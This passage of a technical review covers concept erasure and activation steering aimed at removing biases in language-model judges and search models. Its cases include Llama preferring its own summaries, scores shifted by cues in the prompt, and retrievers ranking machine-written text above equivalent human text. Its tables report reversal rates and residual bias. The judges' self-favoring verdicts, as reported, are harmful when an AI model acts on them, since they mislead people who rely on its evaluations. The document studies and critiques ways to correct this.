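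| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect, so the models were relying on something in the directions that LEACE removed. But scrubbing damaged Pythia 12B so badly that it predicted text worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies.

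Some of that loss in performance is unavoidable, because a model needs information about parts of speech to predict the next word. Removing authorship may reduce performance less. Authorship has two classes, so LEACE would remove one direction per layer, compared with 17 for the 18 parts of speech in Belrose and colleagues' experiments on BERT. They call for tests on narrower concepts that measure how the model's behavior changes.

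The choice of erasure method could distort the results of an experiment on judges. LEACE and SAL both linearly removed part-of-speech information, but SAL did much more damage, so using it alone would have exaggerated how much the models depended on parts of speech. The choice of method can also change which layer seems important. When the researchers edited one layer of BERT at a time, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. INLP's result is hard to attribute to the concept because the method had removed 360 dimensions.

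After scrubbing, each layer can still use nonlinear traces of authorship in its input, so unchanged verdicts would not prove that the judge ignores authorship. A later section covers behavior that persists after erasure.

### Removing nonlinear traces

To stop any classifier from recovering a concept, an edit must make the activations statistically independent of it. The activations for each value of the concept must have the same distribution, including variances and correlations as well as averages. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) tries to match the distributions with a projection. Removing more dimensions makes the concept harder to recover but leaves less room for other information.

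*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents Obliviator, a method that trains a series of small networks to transform the activations gradually. Each network reduces the transformed activations' dependence on the unwanted concept, using a measure called HSIC, while preserving their dependence on the original activations and, if available, on task labels. HSIC measures correlations across a large family of nonlinear functions. With a suitable family, it is zero only if the transformed activations and the concept are independent.

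On BERT's activations, the best earlier methods left nonlinear classifiers 8 to 14 points above chance at detecting gender or race, while Obliviator reduced them to about chance. The loss in performance on the main task depended on the model and on whether Obliviator had task labels to guide it. The loss was smaller for DeepSeek 7B than for BERT, which Akbari and colleagues attribute to better separation of gender and profession in the newer model's activations. The trade-off between erasure and task performance became worse when the link between the concept and the task was stronger in the training data than in reality. For a judge, that could happen if nearly all the good texts in the training data were machine-written.

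Obliviator's output may have a different number of dimensions from the original activation, so researchers cannot always put it back into the model. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) avoid this problem in *MANCE* by editing the activations directly. They assume that natural activations occupy a small, structured region of the space, and that moving an activation outside it damages other information. For each text, MANCE finds the most similar unedited activations and computes the main directions in which they vary. It then trains a small neural network to detect the concept and moves the activation only along those directions to make detection harder. MANCE repeats this process many times, regularly retraining the detector.

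The strongest version, MANCE++, starts with LEACE and then removes the largest differences in covariance between the classes, the kind of trace that survived LEACE in the vision model. Avitan and colleagues tested it on 13 language models with up to 27 billion parameters, removing gender, sycophancy or safety. For each combination, they also measured the loss of accuracy on one property they wanted to keep. The table shows what remained when that loss was at most 1 point:

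| Method | Accuracy above chance at detecting the concept (points) | Cases reduced to chance |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 of 38 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 7 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 of 33 |

The totals differ because the averages exclude edits that did more damage than the limit allowed. With a limit of 3 points, MANCE++ reduced the average to 0.0 and reached chance in 32 of 37 cases. The comparison with Obliviator is less certain, because the paper's tables give different counts of how many of its edits stayed within the limits.

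The test most relevant to judges removed information about safety from the representations of response pairs while preserving information about which response was more helpful. MANCE++ reduced safety probes to chance in 11 of the 13 models while losing at most 1 point on helpfulness. Gender was harder to remove because it correlates strongly with profession. MANCE++ reduced gender probes to chance in only 3 models when the loss was limited to 1 point, but in 12 when the limit was 5 points. These figures come from probes trained on the edited activations, not from the models' own outputs. Each test also measured only one preserved property, so it could miss damage to others.

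Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and reconstruct data. The encoder turns an activation into a new vector, and the decoder reconstructs the activation from that vector and the concept's label. Because the decoder already receives the label, the vector doesn't need to contain it. Training minimizes

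*reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(new vector, concept)*

The second term penalizes any trace of the concept in the vector, and λ controls the strength of the penalty. On the biographies, this preserved profession better than Obliviator at similar levels of gender detection:

| Source of activations | Gender accuracy after erasure (%) | Profession accuracy, autoencoder (%) | Profession accuracy, Obliviator (%) |
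|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56 | 74 | 56–61 |
| GPT-2 | 58 | 70 | 56–65 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57 | 76 | 50–70 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63 | 81 | 66–74 |

The autoencoder did this without profession labels, while the higher Obliviator figure for BERT comes from a version that used them. Gender detection remained a little above chance, especially for Llama, so erasure was incomplete.

A researcher could also use the decoder to put the result back into a model, by reconstructing every activation with the same label, such as "human-written", whoever wrote the text. Simai and colleagues tried a related edit for toxicity in Qwen2.5-7B, adding the difference between the "non-toxic" and "toxic" reconstructions to the model's activations as it generated text. Average toxicity fell from 0.163 to 0.074, while perplexity rose from 3.44 to 3.81 and the text became slightly less relevant to the prompt.

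Simai and colleagues prove that a method with perfect reconstruction and complete independence from the concept would remove the concept and preserve everything else. The proof assumes that everything else is independent of the concept. If machine texts are better on average, quality carries information about authorship, so no method can remove all information about authorship and preserve all information about quality. In their simulations, a weak dependence caused only a small loss.

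Perfect erasure would also make a judge that compares pairs choose machine text exactly half the time, averaged over both orders. If the activations contained no trace of which text was machine-written, the judge would choose the first text equally often whether a human or a machine wrote it. If it chose the first text in 60 percent of pairs, it would choose the machine text 60 percent of the time when that text came first and 40 percent when it came second, which averages to 50. In the earlier lamp example, that would be 5 points below the blind readers' rate. Fitting the eraser to pairs of equal quality could avoid this, because authorship in those pairs would not indicate which text was better.

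## Steering a judge away from its bias

Two recent studies edited judges' activations, and both used steering instead of erasure. Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations. It is simple to apply and can reverse most of a judge's verdicts, but it supports weaker conclusions than erasure does about where a bias comes from.

### The same push for every input

Steering replaces an activation *h* with

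*h + αv*

where *v* is a direction and *α* sets the strength and sign of the push. The change is the same whatever the judge is reading. Erasure changes each activation by a different amount, depending on how far it already lies along the direction to be removed.

In the earlier example with style and quality, human texts averaged (0, 0), machine texts averaged (2, 1), and the judge scored machine texts 2 points higher. Subtracting (2, 1) from every text would lower the average machine score from 2 to 0 and the average human score from 0 to −2, so the gap would still be 2 points. LEACE closed the gap by moving the two groups toward each other.

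Steering can have a larger effect when a judge compares two texts in one prompt. Let *z* be the judge's log-odds of choosing the machine text, which it chooses when *z* is above zero. If steering lowers *z* by 1 in every pair, the judge reverses its choice wherever *z* was between 0 and 1. In those pairs it only slightly preferred the machine text, perhaps because of that text's style or because the human text contained an error. Real judges are not linear, so the same vector can affect some pairs more than others, but the method does not specifically target the biased verdicts.

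Successful steering shows that a change along a direction is enough to move the judge's verdict, but not that the bias normally depends on that direction. Suppose machine style adds 2 undeserved points to a text's score, and the judge separately represents how strict it should be. Steering it toward strictness could lower every score by 2 points. A researcher who looked only at machine texts would think the bias was gone, even though human texts now scored 2 points too low. Erasing the strictness direction would leave the advantage of machine texts unchanged, because the bias never depended on it.

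### Llama and its own summaries

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to steer the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B away from preferring its own summaries. Llama and GPT-3.5 each wrote one-sentence summaries of 1,000 news articles, and Llama then chose between the two summaries of each article. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and discarded any pair for which Llama's choice changed with the order.

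Three models from other families, Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, voted on which summary was better. The researchers treated the majority's choice as correct and sorted Llama's verdicts into three groups:

- In biased verdicts, Llama chose its own summary and the panel preferred GPT-3.5's.
- In legitimate verdicts, both preferred Llama's summary.
- In agreement verdicts, both preferred GPT-3.5's.

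The study leaves out a fourth possibility, in which Llama wrongly chooses GPT-3.5's summary. An overcorrected judge would make exactly this error.

Llama judged the summaries under two prompts. One hid who had written them. The other labeled them as Llama's or another model's and told Llama to consider its own writing preferences.

The researchers built a steering vector for each prompt in two ways. For the mean-difference vector, they averaged Llama's activations over examples with unbiased verdicts and subtracted the average over biased ones, using the last ten token positions. For the optimized vector, they froze the model and adjusted the vector by gradient descent to minimize

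*−log P(GPT-3.5's summary) − log(1 − P(Llama's summary))*

They trained it on the fifth of the biased verdicts in which Llama had been most confident in its own summary.

They compared the vectors with two simpler remedies. One was a prompt that warned Llama about self-preference. The other was direct preference optimization, which fine-tunes a model to prefer the better of two answers. For this training, they used the panel's choices from all three groups. The table shows how often each intervention reversed Llama's verdict.

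| Intervention | Biased verdicts reversed (%) | Agreement verdicts reversed (%) | Legitimate verdicts reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 0 | 88 | 100 |
| Preference fine-tuning | 49 | 8 | 11 |
| Optimized vector, authors shown | 23 | 83 | 78 |
| Mean-difference vector, authors shown | 97 | 20 | 93 |
| Optimized vector, authors hidden | 97 | 50 | 47 |
| Mean-difference vector, authors hidden | 97 | 23 | 87 |

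Three of the four vectors reversed 97 percent of the biased verdicts, but they also reversed between 47 and 93 percent of the legitimate ones.

Two rows of the table are hard to believe. One implies that a warning about self-preference reversed none of the biased verdicts but nearly all the correct ones. The other, for the optimized vector with the authors shown, has a similar pattern. Both rows would make more sense if their last two figures were the share of verdicts that stayed the same, because the interventions would then have had very little effect. But the paper defines all the figures as reversals, and the row for fine-tuning makes sense only on that definition. The result for the optimized vector with the authors hidden is the safest to interpret, because its figures of 50 and 47 percent mean nearly the same thing under either definition.

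### Counting repairs and damage

These rates alone do not show whether an intervention makes the judge more accurate, because that also depends on how many verdicts fall into each group. If, for illustration, 100 verdicts consist of 20 biased, 50 agreement and 30 legitimate ones, Llama has 80 correct verdicts before any intervention. The last row adds a crude rule for comparison.

| Intervention | Verdicts repaired | Verdicts broken | Correct afterward |
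|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized vector, authors hidden | 19 | 39 | 60 |
| Mean-difference vector, authors hidden | 19 | 38 | 62 |
| Preference fine-tuning | 10 | 7 | 83 |
| Always choosing GPT-3.5's summary | 20 | 30 | 70 |

The optimized vector corrects almost every biased verdict but overturns twice as many correct ones. Both vectors leave Llama less accurate than a judge that never reads the summaries and always picks GPT-3.5's. Fine-tuning corrects half as many biased verdicts as the vectors do, but it is the only intervention in the table that helps overall. Its figures may overstate its benefit, because the researchers fine-tuned Llama on examples from all three groups and report no separate test set.

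Barzdukas and colleagues also report that steering moved Llama's average probability of choosing its own summary toward the panel's rate. This is weak evidence, because the average can move toward the panel's rate even as Llama makes more errors. In the example, the panel prefers Llama's summary in 30 of the 100 pairs, and Llama chooses it in 50. Steering with the optimized vector lowers that to about 42, which is closer to 30, but Llama gets 20 more verdicts wrong.

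The optimized vector would break even only if about a third of all verdicts were biased, and the real share was probably lower. People checked 283 of the panel's decisions and agreed with 80.2 percent of them. The rate was 84.7 percent for legitimate verdicts, 90.5 percent for agreement verdicts and 43.8 percent for biased ones. Since the overall rate is a weighted average of these, biased verdicts must have made up between 11 and 22 percent of those checked. At any share in that range, the optimized vector would have done more harm than good.

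The low figure for biased verdicts is also a problem for the headline result. People sided with the panel in fewer than half of the pairs in which Llama was supposedly biased. If they preferred Llama's summary in the rest, many of these verdicts were not errors by human standards. In that case, a vector that reversed 97 of 100 such verdicts would correct about 42 and make about 55 wrong. Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that the panel struggled with these ambiguous pairs, which matter most for measuring self-preference.

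### Less bias, or just the other summary?

The mean-difference vectors reversed most verdicts for Llama's summary, right or wrong, and few verdicts for GPT-3.5's. A vector that encoded "choose the other model's summary" would produce the same pattern. With the authors shown, the prompt printed in the paper requires the answer "Mine" or "Other", so the vector may have done little more than make the word "Other" more likely.

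The way the researchers built the vectors makes this reading plausible. In every biased example, Llama had chosen its own summary. If it had mostly chosen GPT-3.5's in the unbiased examples, the difference between the averages would contain the choice itself along with any bias behind it. The self-authorship vector that Ackerman and Panickssery found has the same ambiguity. The optimized vector's training supports this reading more clearly. GPT-3.5's summary was the right answer in every training example, so a vector that made Llama choose it every time would have minimized the loss, with no penalty for reversing legitimate verdicts.

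When the authors were hidden, the optimized vector reversed about half of the correct verdicts for either model's summary. A push toward the answer "1" or "2" would do this if each summary came first equally often, but that push should also have reversed only half of the biased verdicts, and the vector reversed 97 percent of them. It may have worked best on biased verdicts because the researchers trained it on some of them.

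In another interpretation, Barzdukas and colleagues take the 97 percent as evidence that self-preference is represented at least partly linearly, and the damage to correct verdicts as evidence that it also involves several directions or a nonlinear representation. They suggest that biased verdicts might depend on one direction, and legitimate and agreement verdicts on others. The abstract of *Breaking the Mirror* describes the damage as a key limitation. The team also thinks that position bias obscured the signal despite their precautions, and recommends having judges score one summary at a time.

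Their interpretation is possible, but the experiment gives little reason to prefer it to the simpler one. A vector that pushes a two-way choice in one direction will reverse many verdicts regardless of how the model represents self-preference. The paper also reports no comparison with random vectors of the same length, which would show how many verdicts an arbitrary push of that size reverses.

A vector can also be better at creating a bias than at removing one. In earlier experiments on Llama's summaries, members of the same team added a vector at layer 12, and Llama switched to its own summary in about 85 percent of the pairs in which it had chosen GPT-3.5's. Subtracting the vector corrected only about 26 percent of the biased verdicts. Adding vectors at layers 14 to 16 increased self-preference substantially, but subtracting them did not reduce it. If Llama's self-preference normally came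 from where its activations lie along these directions, subtracting the vectors should have had more effect.

Some of the verdicts may not have involved self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues, five of whom also worked on the steering study, later found that most measured self-preference disappears when another model's equally poor answer replaces the judge's own. On questions that a judge had answered badly, its uncertainty about its own answer had a correlation of 0.85 with its uncertainty about the substitute. They warn that interventions may therefore target this noise instead of real self-preference. The same substitution would also be a good test of a steering vector. If the vector reversed Llama's verdicts just as often when a third model had written the rejected summary, its effect could not be specific to Llama's own work.

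### Steering with cues in the prompt

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, studied scores for single answers and used more controls. They collected answers by six models to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks. For each of seven cues, they made a favorable and an unfavorable version of each answer without changing its facts or logic. One cue, for example, was a note that most reviewers had found the answer helpful or unhelpful. Seven judges scored the answers from 1 to 10, and the researchers examined the activations of three of them, mainly Llama 3.1 8B.

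To find a direction for a cue, they recorded the activation at the last position of the prompt with and without the cue. They kept only the pairs where the cue changed the score by at least 2 points in the expected direction. Three of their six methods summarized the differences within these pairs, for instance by averaging them. The other three trained linear classifiers to separate ordinary activations from strongly displaced ones. Directions from methods in the same group were nearly identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.91, while directions from different groups had similarities of 0.55 to 0.65.

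The researchers then added each vector at one layer while Llama scored answers without a cue. They used the greatest strength that kept at least 93 percent of the outputs valid and disturbed the ranking of answers no more than a written cue did. The table compares the effect of each unfavorable cue with the effects of its own vector, another cue's vector and a random vector. The last three columns show how far the distribution of scores moved, in points.

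| Unfavorable cue | Average change from the cue | Shift from its vector | Shift from another cue's vector | Shift from a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most reviewers disliked the answer | −1.56 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| An extremist wrote it | −0.94 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| It lacks citations | −0.79 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Shorter wording | −0.60 | 1.46 | Not reported | 0.19 |
| "Raw AI output" that nobody reviewed | −0.57 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
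| "GPT-2:" before the answer | −0.38 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Each cue's vector moved scores 6 to 11 times as far as random vectors of the same length, so the effect did not come only from disturbing the model. But each vector also moved scores two to three times as far as the written cue did on average, so the direction may have less effect when a judge reads an ordinary cue than it had in this experiment.

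Vectors from other cues had about 40 to 45 percent of the effect of the matching vector. Xu and colleagues conclude that the cues share a small set of directions and that each also has its own component. The shared part may have little to do with bias. Every vector comes from cases in which the score fell by at least 2 points, so all of them could include a general signal for a low score. Researchers could test this by computing a direction from answers that scored low because they were wrong, then measuring how much of each cue's vector lies along it.

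Steering also worked in reverse. Subtracting a vector from answers whose scores a cue had lowered moved the distribution of scores 52 to 62 percent of the way back to the original, or 45 to 54 percent for answers not used to compute the vector. Asking a model to rewrite the answer in neutral terms moved it only 9 to 15 percent of the way.

This test included only answers that had already lost at least 2 points to a cue. Subtracting the same vector from every answer might also raise the scores of unaffected ones, much as Llama's vectors reversed legitimate verdicts. As an extension, Xu and colleagues suggest steering only when a cue seems likely to lower the score. They trained a simple predictor on the activations' positions along the bias directions and tested it on three new benchmarks. It identified answers that would lose at least a point with an AUROC of 82 percent, compared with about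 62 percent for a language model that read only the text. The predictor would still miss some affected answers and flag some fairly scored ones.

Steering can also change how a judge ranks answers, which wouldn't happen if it lowered every score equally. When Llama was steered with the vector for reviewers' opinions, the rank correlation between its new and original scores was only 0.58, compared with 0.95 for random vectors.

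### What the model labels can and cannot show

The cue that Xu and colleagues call Prestige comes closest to an author label. They put "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" before an answer and left the rest unchanged. On average, "GPT-4:" raised Llama's score by 0.01 points, and "GPT-2:" lowered it by 0.38. The penalty for "GPT-2:" appeared on all nine benchmarks and ranged from 0.18 to 0.55 points.

Both labels name a machine, and models wrote all the answers, so the difference between the labels reflects the reputation of the named model rather than a preference between machine and human authors. The "GPT-4:" label also gave answers almost no advantage, so there was little for steering to remove. Xu and colleagues report no steering results for either label, so their study does not show whether a vector could control this effect.

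The steered cue closest to machine authorship is the note calling an answer "raw AI output that has not been reviewed by any human". Subtracting its vector undid about half of the penalty. But the note makes two claims, that an AI wrote the answer and that nobody checked it, and the vector could represent either. The label experiment on conference papers had the same ambiguity.

The vector also comes from comparing the same answer with and without the note, so any traces of a machine's style cancel out. Subtracting the vector could therefore weaken the penalty for the note without changing the favoritism toward unlabeled machine text.

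Xu and colleagues claim that their vectors are sufficient to reproduce and partly reverse biased scores, but they do not claim that a judge normally depends on these directions alone. To test whether it does, researchers could copy only the component along one direction from a prompt with the cue into the same prompt without it, and measure how much of the usual penalty appears. They could then restore that component to its normal value in the prompt with the cue and measure how much of the penalty remains.

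Erasure would be another test, and Xu and colleagues mention LEACE as a natural alternative to their vectors. Removing a single direction might not be enough. At layer 25 of Llama, the main direction accounted for 39 to 47 percent of the variation in how a cue shifted the activations, and capturing most of that variation took three to five directions.

### A direction from the texts themselves

Laubrock steered models along a direction computed from unlabeled human and machine texts. The experiment tests whether a model uses a difference between human and machine texts as one would expect. It doesn't measure favoritism, because the models had to identify the author, not choose the better text.

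The texts were German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries. Laubrock computed the mean difference between machine and human texts at the last position of the prompt and pushed other texts along it by two standard deviations. For comparison, Laubrock used 100 control directions, of which 50 were random and 50 were differences between random groups of texts by the same kind of author.

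In 11 of 17 combinations of model, text type and layer, steering along the authorship direction affected the answer no more than the controls did. In the other six, steering toward "AI" made the model more likely to answer "human". All six involved Gemma 3 or Qwen3 models that already tended to get the answer backward on those texts. Laubrock cautions that none of the six results would remain statistically significant after correcting for 17 tests. At the last position, the difference between the two groups also already includes the difference in the model's upcoming answers. Steering along it should therefore reproduce the backward answers, so the six results are not independent evidence of how the models process authorship. Steering at the words of the text or at an earlier layer would be a better test, but Laubrock did not try it.

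The same method gave a different result when models judged whether negated statements were true. In two models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, probes could detect the truth almost perfectly both before and after fine-tuning. Steering the models toward "true" had no more effect than the controls before fine-tuning, but afterward it made both models clearly more likely to answer "true". Fine-tuning had changed how the models used information they already represented.

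How a judge uses authorship could depend on its training in the same way. Subtracting the machine-authorship direction to reduce favoritism might have no effect on one judge and increase another's preference for machine text, even if probes detected authorship equally well in both.

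## Removing the machine-written direction from search models

Source bias is the tendency of search models to rank machine-written passages above equivalent human-written ones. Unlike the steering studies on judges, research on this bias includes a direct test of erasure, in which researchers removed the direction that separates machine from human text and then measured how much of the preference remained.

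### A score with no later layers

The models in these experiments turn a query into one vector, *q*, and each passage into another, *v*, called an embedding. A passage's score is the dot product of the two:

*score = q · v*

Suppose the first number in each vector represents the topic and the second represents machine style. For the query (1, 0.5), a human description of a desk lamp at (0.80, 0.10) scores 0.85, and a machine description at (0.78, 0.30) scores 0.93. The machine text ranks first although it matches the topic slightly less well. Deleting the second number from each vector changes the scores to 0.80 and 0.78, so the human text ranks first.

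Removing the direction from a search model is a cleaner test than editing a judge, whose later layers may recover authorship after the edit. A search model of this kind represents each passage as one embedding and then computes only a dot product, so no later step can rebuild the removed direction.

Older search methods match words instead of embeddings. They show no uniform preference for human-written or machine-written text, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

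### Which models favor machine text

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 search models on 14 datasets. Each dataset contained human-written passages and Llama 2 rewrites meant to preserve their meaning, and the models ranked both versions in the same search.

To measure source preference, the researchers weighted each of the top five results by 1/log₂(1 + *i*), where *i* is its place in the ranking. The preference is the human passages' share of the total weight minus the machine passages' share, so a negative value means the search model favors machine text. If machine passages take first, third and fourth place, their share of the weight is 65 percent and the preference is −0.31.

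Five of the models were trained on relevance labels, mainly from MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages that people marked as answers. They favored machine text in all 70 combinations of model and dataset, and 61 of the results were statistically significant. Their average preferences ranged from −0.099 to −0.115, which means machine text received about 55 percent of the weight. General-purpose embedding models favored machine text in only 29 of 70 combinations, and models trained without relevance labels did so in 16 of 42.

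Huang and colleagues then trained the three models without labels on MS MARCO. On that dataset, Contriever's preference went from +0.280 to +0.012, and SimCSE's from +0.384 to −0.053. Across all datasets, 34 of 42 results moved toward machine text. In the other eight, the model already favored machine text and came to favor it less. Training on MS MARCO therefore seems to pull models toward a moderate preference for machine text, wherever they start.

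Length explains part of the preference. The machine passages were usually shorter than the human ones, and search models often favor short passages. When the researchers replaced the machine passages with versions longer than the originals, the five models' bias shrank, often substantially, but the models still favored machine text on most datasets.

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, also compared models before and after training, and they varied the training text. They measured ranking quality with NDCG, a standard score that is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top. They calculated it once counting only the human passages as relevant and once counting only the machine passages. The table shows the difference between the two scores for the top result, as a percentage of their average. (The paper's printed formula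 divides by their sum, but its figures match the average.) Negative values again mean the model favored machine text.

| Training | Contriever, SciFact | Contriever, NQ320K | E5, SciFact | E5, NQ320K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relevance labels | +19.9 | +17.7 | −117.2 | +51.0 |
| MS MARCO | −25.5 | −22.6 | −37.7 | −17.2 |
| Human passages from the same dataset | −16.5 | +96.4 | −10.0 | +43.7 |
| Machine versions of those passages | −57.1 | −49.7 | −16.7 | −5.7 |

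Xion and Nejdl conclude that training on MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings toward machine text, but in their results E5 moved the other way on SciFact, as did two other models on NQ320K, from −95.6 to +7.4 and from −91.3 to −5.3. Those two models had also become very poor at searching SciFact, so their preferences there mean little. The results show more clearly that the training text can reverse a preference. Contriever strongly favored the human passages in NQ320K after training on them, and the machine versions after training on those instead.

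### How training could create the direction

The passages that people marked as relevant in MS MARCO are, on average, more predictable to a language model than the rest of the collection, and their words are slightly rarer. Machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. Both differences in predictability, measured by perplexity, are modest, at 0.21 and 0.27 standard deviations. Huang and colleagues call such a property an artifact if it separates relevant passages from others largely regardless of the query.

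Their mathematical argument concerns contrastive training, which teaches a model to pick the relevant passage (the positive) from a group that also contains other passages (the negatives). The best possible score for a passage *d* is

*score(q, d) = log [P(d | q, positive) / P(d | q, negative)] + C(q)*

where *C(q)* is the same for every passage. If a passage consists of content *M* and artifacts *A*, the logarithm splits in two:

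*log [P(M | q, positive) / P(M | q, negative)] + log [P(A | q, M, positive) / P(A | q, M, negative)]*

The second term disappears only if the artifacts are equally common among positives and negatives with the same content. If 60 percent of the positives with a given content are polished, compared with 40 percent of the negatives, a polished passage gains log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, and an unpolished one loses the same amount. A machine rewrite that polishes an unpolished passage would then raise its score by 0.81 points without making it more relevant.

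This result assumes a perfectly trained model that can represent any scoring function. Connecting it to erasure requires a further approximation, that small changes in style move an embedding by roughly the same vector regardless of content. The artifact term then corresponds to a direction.

The researchers looked for the machine-written direction by subtracting each human passage's embedding from that of its machine version and averaging the differences within each dataset. Most of these averages were more similar to one another than random directions in 768 dimensions, which almost always have a cosine between −0.108 and 0.108. Most were also more similar than chance to the direction from negatives to positives in MS MARCO. When the researchers randomly swapped the human and machine labels within pairs 1,000 times, the alignment was never as strong as with the correct labels.

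These tests show that the directions align more than they would by chance, but not that they are the same. A cosine of 0.2, for example, would be well above chance, but the two directions would still be nearly perpendicular.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence that the artifacts cause the bias. Huang and colleagues trained several models on MS MARCO, changing only the negatives. A hard negative is a passage that looks like a match for the query but that nobody marked as relevant.

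| Negatives used in training | Average source preference | Ranking quality (NDCG, top five) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard negatives only | −0.109 | 0.487 |
| Hard negatives and answers to other queries | −0.099 | 0.493 |
| Answers to other queries | −0.024 | 0.475 |
| Answers to other queries, chosen to resemble this query | −0.023 | 0.478 |

When the negatives were also answers, polish no longer separated them from the positives, and the average bias fell by three quarters. Part of this drop comes from preferences in opposite directions canceling out. The average absolute preference was 0.050 with answers to other queries as negatives, about half the 0.099 with the standard mixture. The last row rules out difficult negatives as the cause of the bias, since the researchers chose those passages for their word overlap with the query.

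### The erasure experiment

The erasure itself needs no retraining. It uses the same kind of projection as the erasure methods described earlier, with *n* as the average difference between machine and human embeddings, scaled to a length of 1:

*v′ = v − (v · n)n*

Huang and colleagues tested whether a direction found on some texts works on others. They estimated *n* without the dataset under test, using 100 pairs of passages from each of the other groups of datasets. The table shows the preference before and after the edit on five datasets, and the share of it that remained on those five and on all 14.

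| Search model | Before | After | Remaining, 5 datasets (%) | Remaining, 14 datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | −0.093 | −0.009 | 10 | 13 |
| RetroMAE | −0.123 | −0.059 | 48 | 39 |
| coCondenser | −0.142 | −0.074 | 52 | 53 |
| TAS-B | −0.150 | −0.098 | 65 | 62 |
| DRAGON | −0.105 | −0.070 | 67 | 68 |

The edit reduced the average bias in all five models, so at least part of the bias depends on this direction. In three of the models, however, more than half of the bias remained. For ANCE, 13 percent of the average bias remained over the 14 datasets, but this figure understates the remaining bias. After the edit, ANCE favored human text on some datasets and machine text on others, and these preferences partly cancel in the average. When the size of each preference is counted regardless of which text it favored, 39 percent remained.

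Removing the direction seems to reduce ranking quality only slightly. The available figures come from an earlier version of the experiment, which estimated the direction from 1,000 pairs per dataset, apparently including the dataset under test. Average NDCG on the five datasets fell by at most 0.003, for example from 0.511 to 0.510 for DRAGON. ANCE's score fell more on two of the 14 datasets, from 0.590 to 0.568 on MS MARCO and from 0.716 to 0.671 on a related set of queries. On both, the edit had turned a slight preference for machine text into a much larger one for human text, so overcorrection may have caused some of the drop.

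The researchers repeated the experiment with passages that Qwen3-32B had rewritten. The edit reduced the bias in 23 of 25 combinations of model and dataset, leaving between 24 percent (ANCE) and 52 percent (TAS-B) of it. In the other two, the original bias was 0.016 or less. But the researchers seem to have recomputed the direction from Qwen's text. If so, the result shows that the method works for a second writer, but it doesn't show that a direction computed from Llama's text removes favoritism toward Qwen's. Only that would show that the edit can handle text from models released later.

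### Why bias remains

On the passages used to estimate *n*, the edit gives the human and machine versions the same average embedding, and therefore the same average score for any query. Rankings on a new dataset can still favor machine text for at least four reasons.

The direction may differ between datasets. If the average difference on the new dataset has a cosine of 0.8 with *n*, removing *n* leaves 60 percent of the difference's length, or 87 percent if the cosine is 0.5. The resulting bias depends on the queries, because only the part of the remaining difference that lies along a query affects that query's scores.

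A query also mostly compares passages on the same topic. Opposite biases that cancel across a whole collection, as in the earlier example of product descriptions and film summaries, can therefore still affect a single search. A question about vaccines brings up mostly medical passages, and if machine rewriting raises their scores, machine text keeps its advantage in the results.

Individual rewrites vary a great deal. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the change from a human passage to its machine version had an average cosine of only 0.15 with the overall direction. In one pair the cosine was −0.22, so the machine version lay further toward the human side than the original. For a query that favors the machine side, removing the direction would help that machine version. Huang and colleagues suggest removing several directions chosen to preserve relevance, instead of just one.

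The preference measure depends on ranks, and two sources with the same average score can still rank differently, just as they can receive different verdicts from a judge. The top five places go to the highest scores, so the source whose scores vary more can take more of those places even when the averages are equal.

The experiments do not show how much each of these contributes. Differences between datasets are probably not the whole explanation, since the earlier version of the experiment left 72 percent of TAS-B's bias and 85 percent of DRAGON's. If removing one direction from a judge left half of its favoritism, that would not by itself show that later layers had rebuilt the concept, because much of the bias remained in these search models even though rebuilding was impossible.

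### Is the direction mostly predictability?

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Perplexity-Trap* that search models score passages higher when their perplexity is low, which benefits machine text because it is more predictable. They had Llama 2 rewrite passages at several sampling temperatures, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Lower temperatures gave lower perplexity and higher relevance scores. For ANCE, the correlation between perplexity and score was below −0.8 on each of three datasets. But temperature can change more than predictability, and people checked only 20 examples per temperature on each dataset.

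To estimate the causal effect, the researchers used a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts a passage's perplexity from its source, human or machine. The second predicts its relevance score from that predicted perplexity. With only two sources, the result is simply

*β = (average machine score − average human score) / (average machine perplexity − average human perplexity)*

If machine passages score 0.3 points higher and their perplexity is 10 points lower, *β* is −0.03. The estimate was negative and statistically significant in 10 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. But the method assumes that a passage's source affects its score only through perplexity. If machine passages also scored higher because they were better organized, the regression would attribute that advantage to perplexity, so it can't show that perplexity is the cause.

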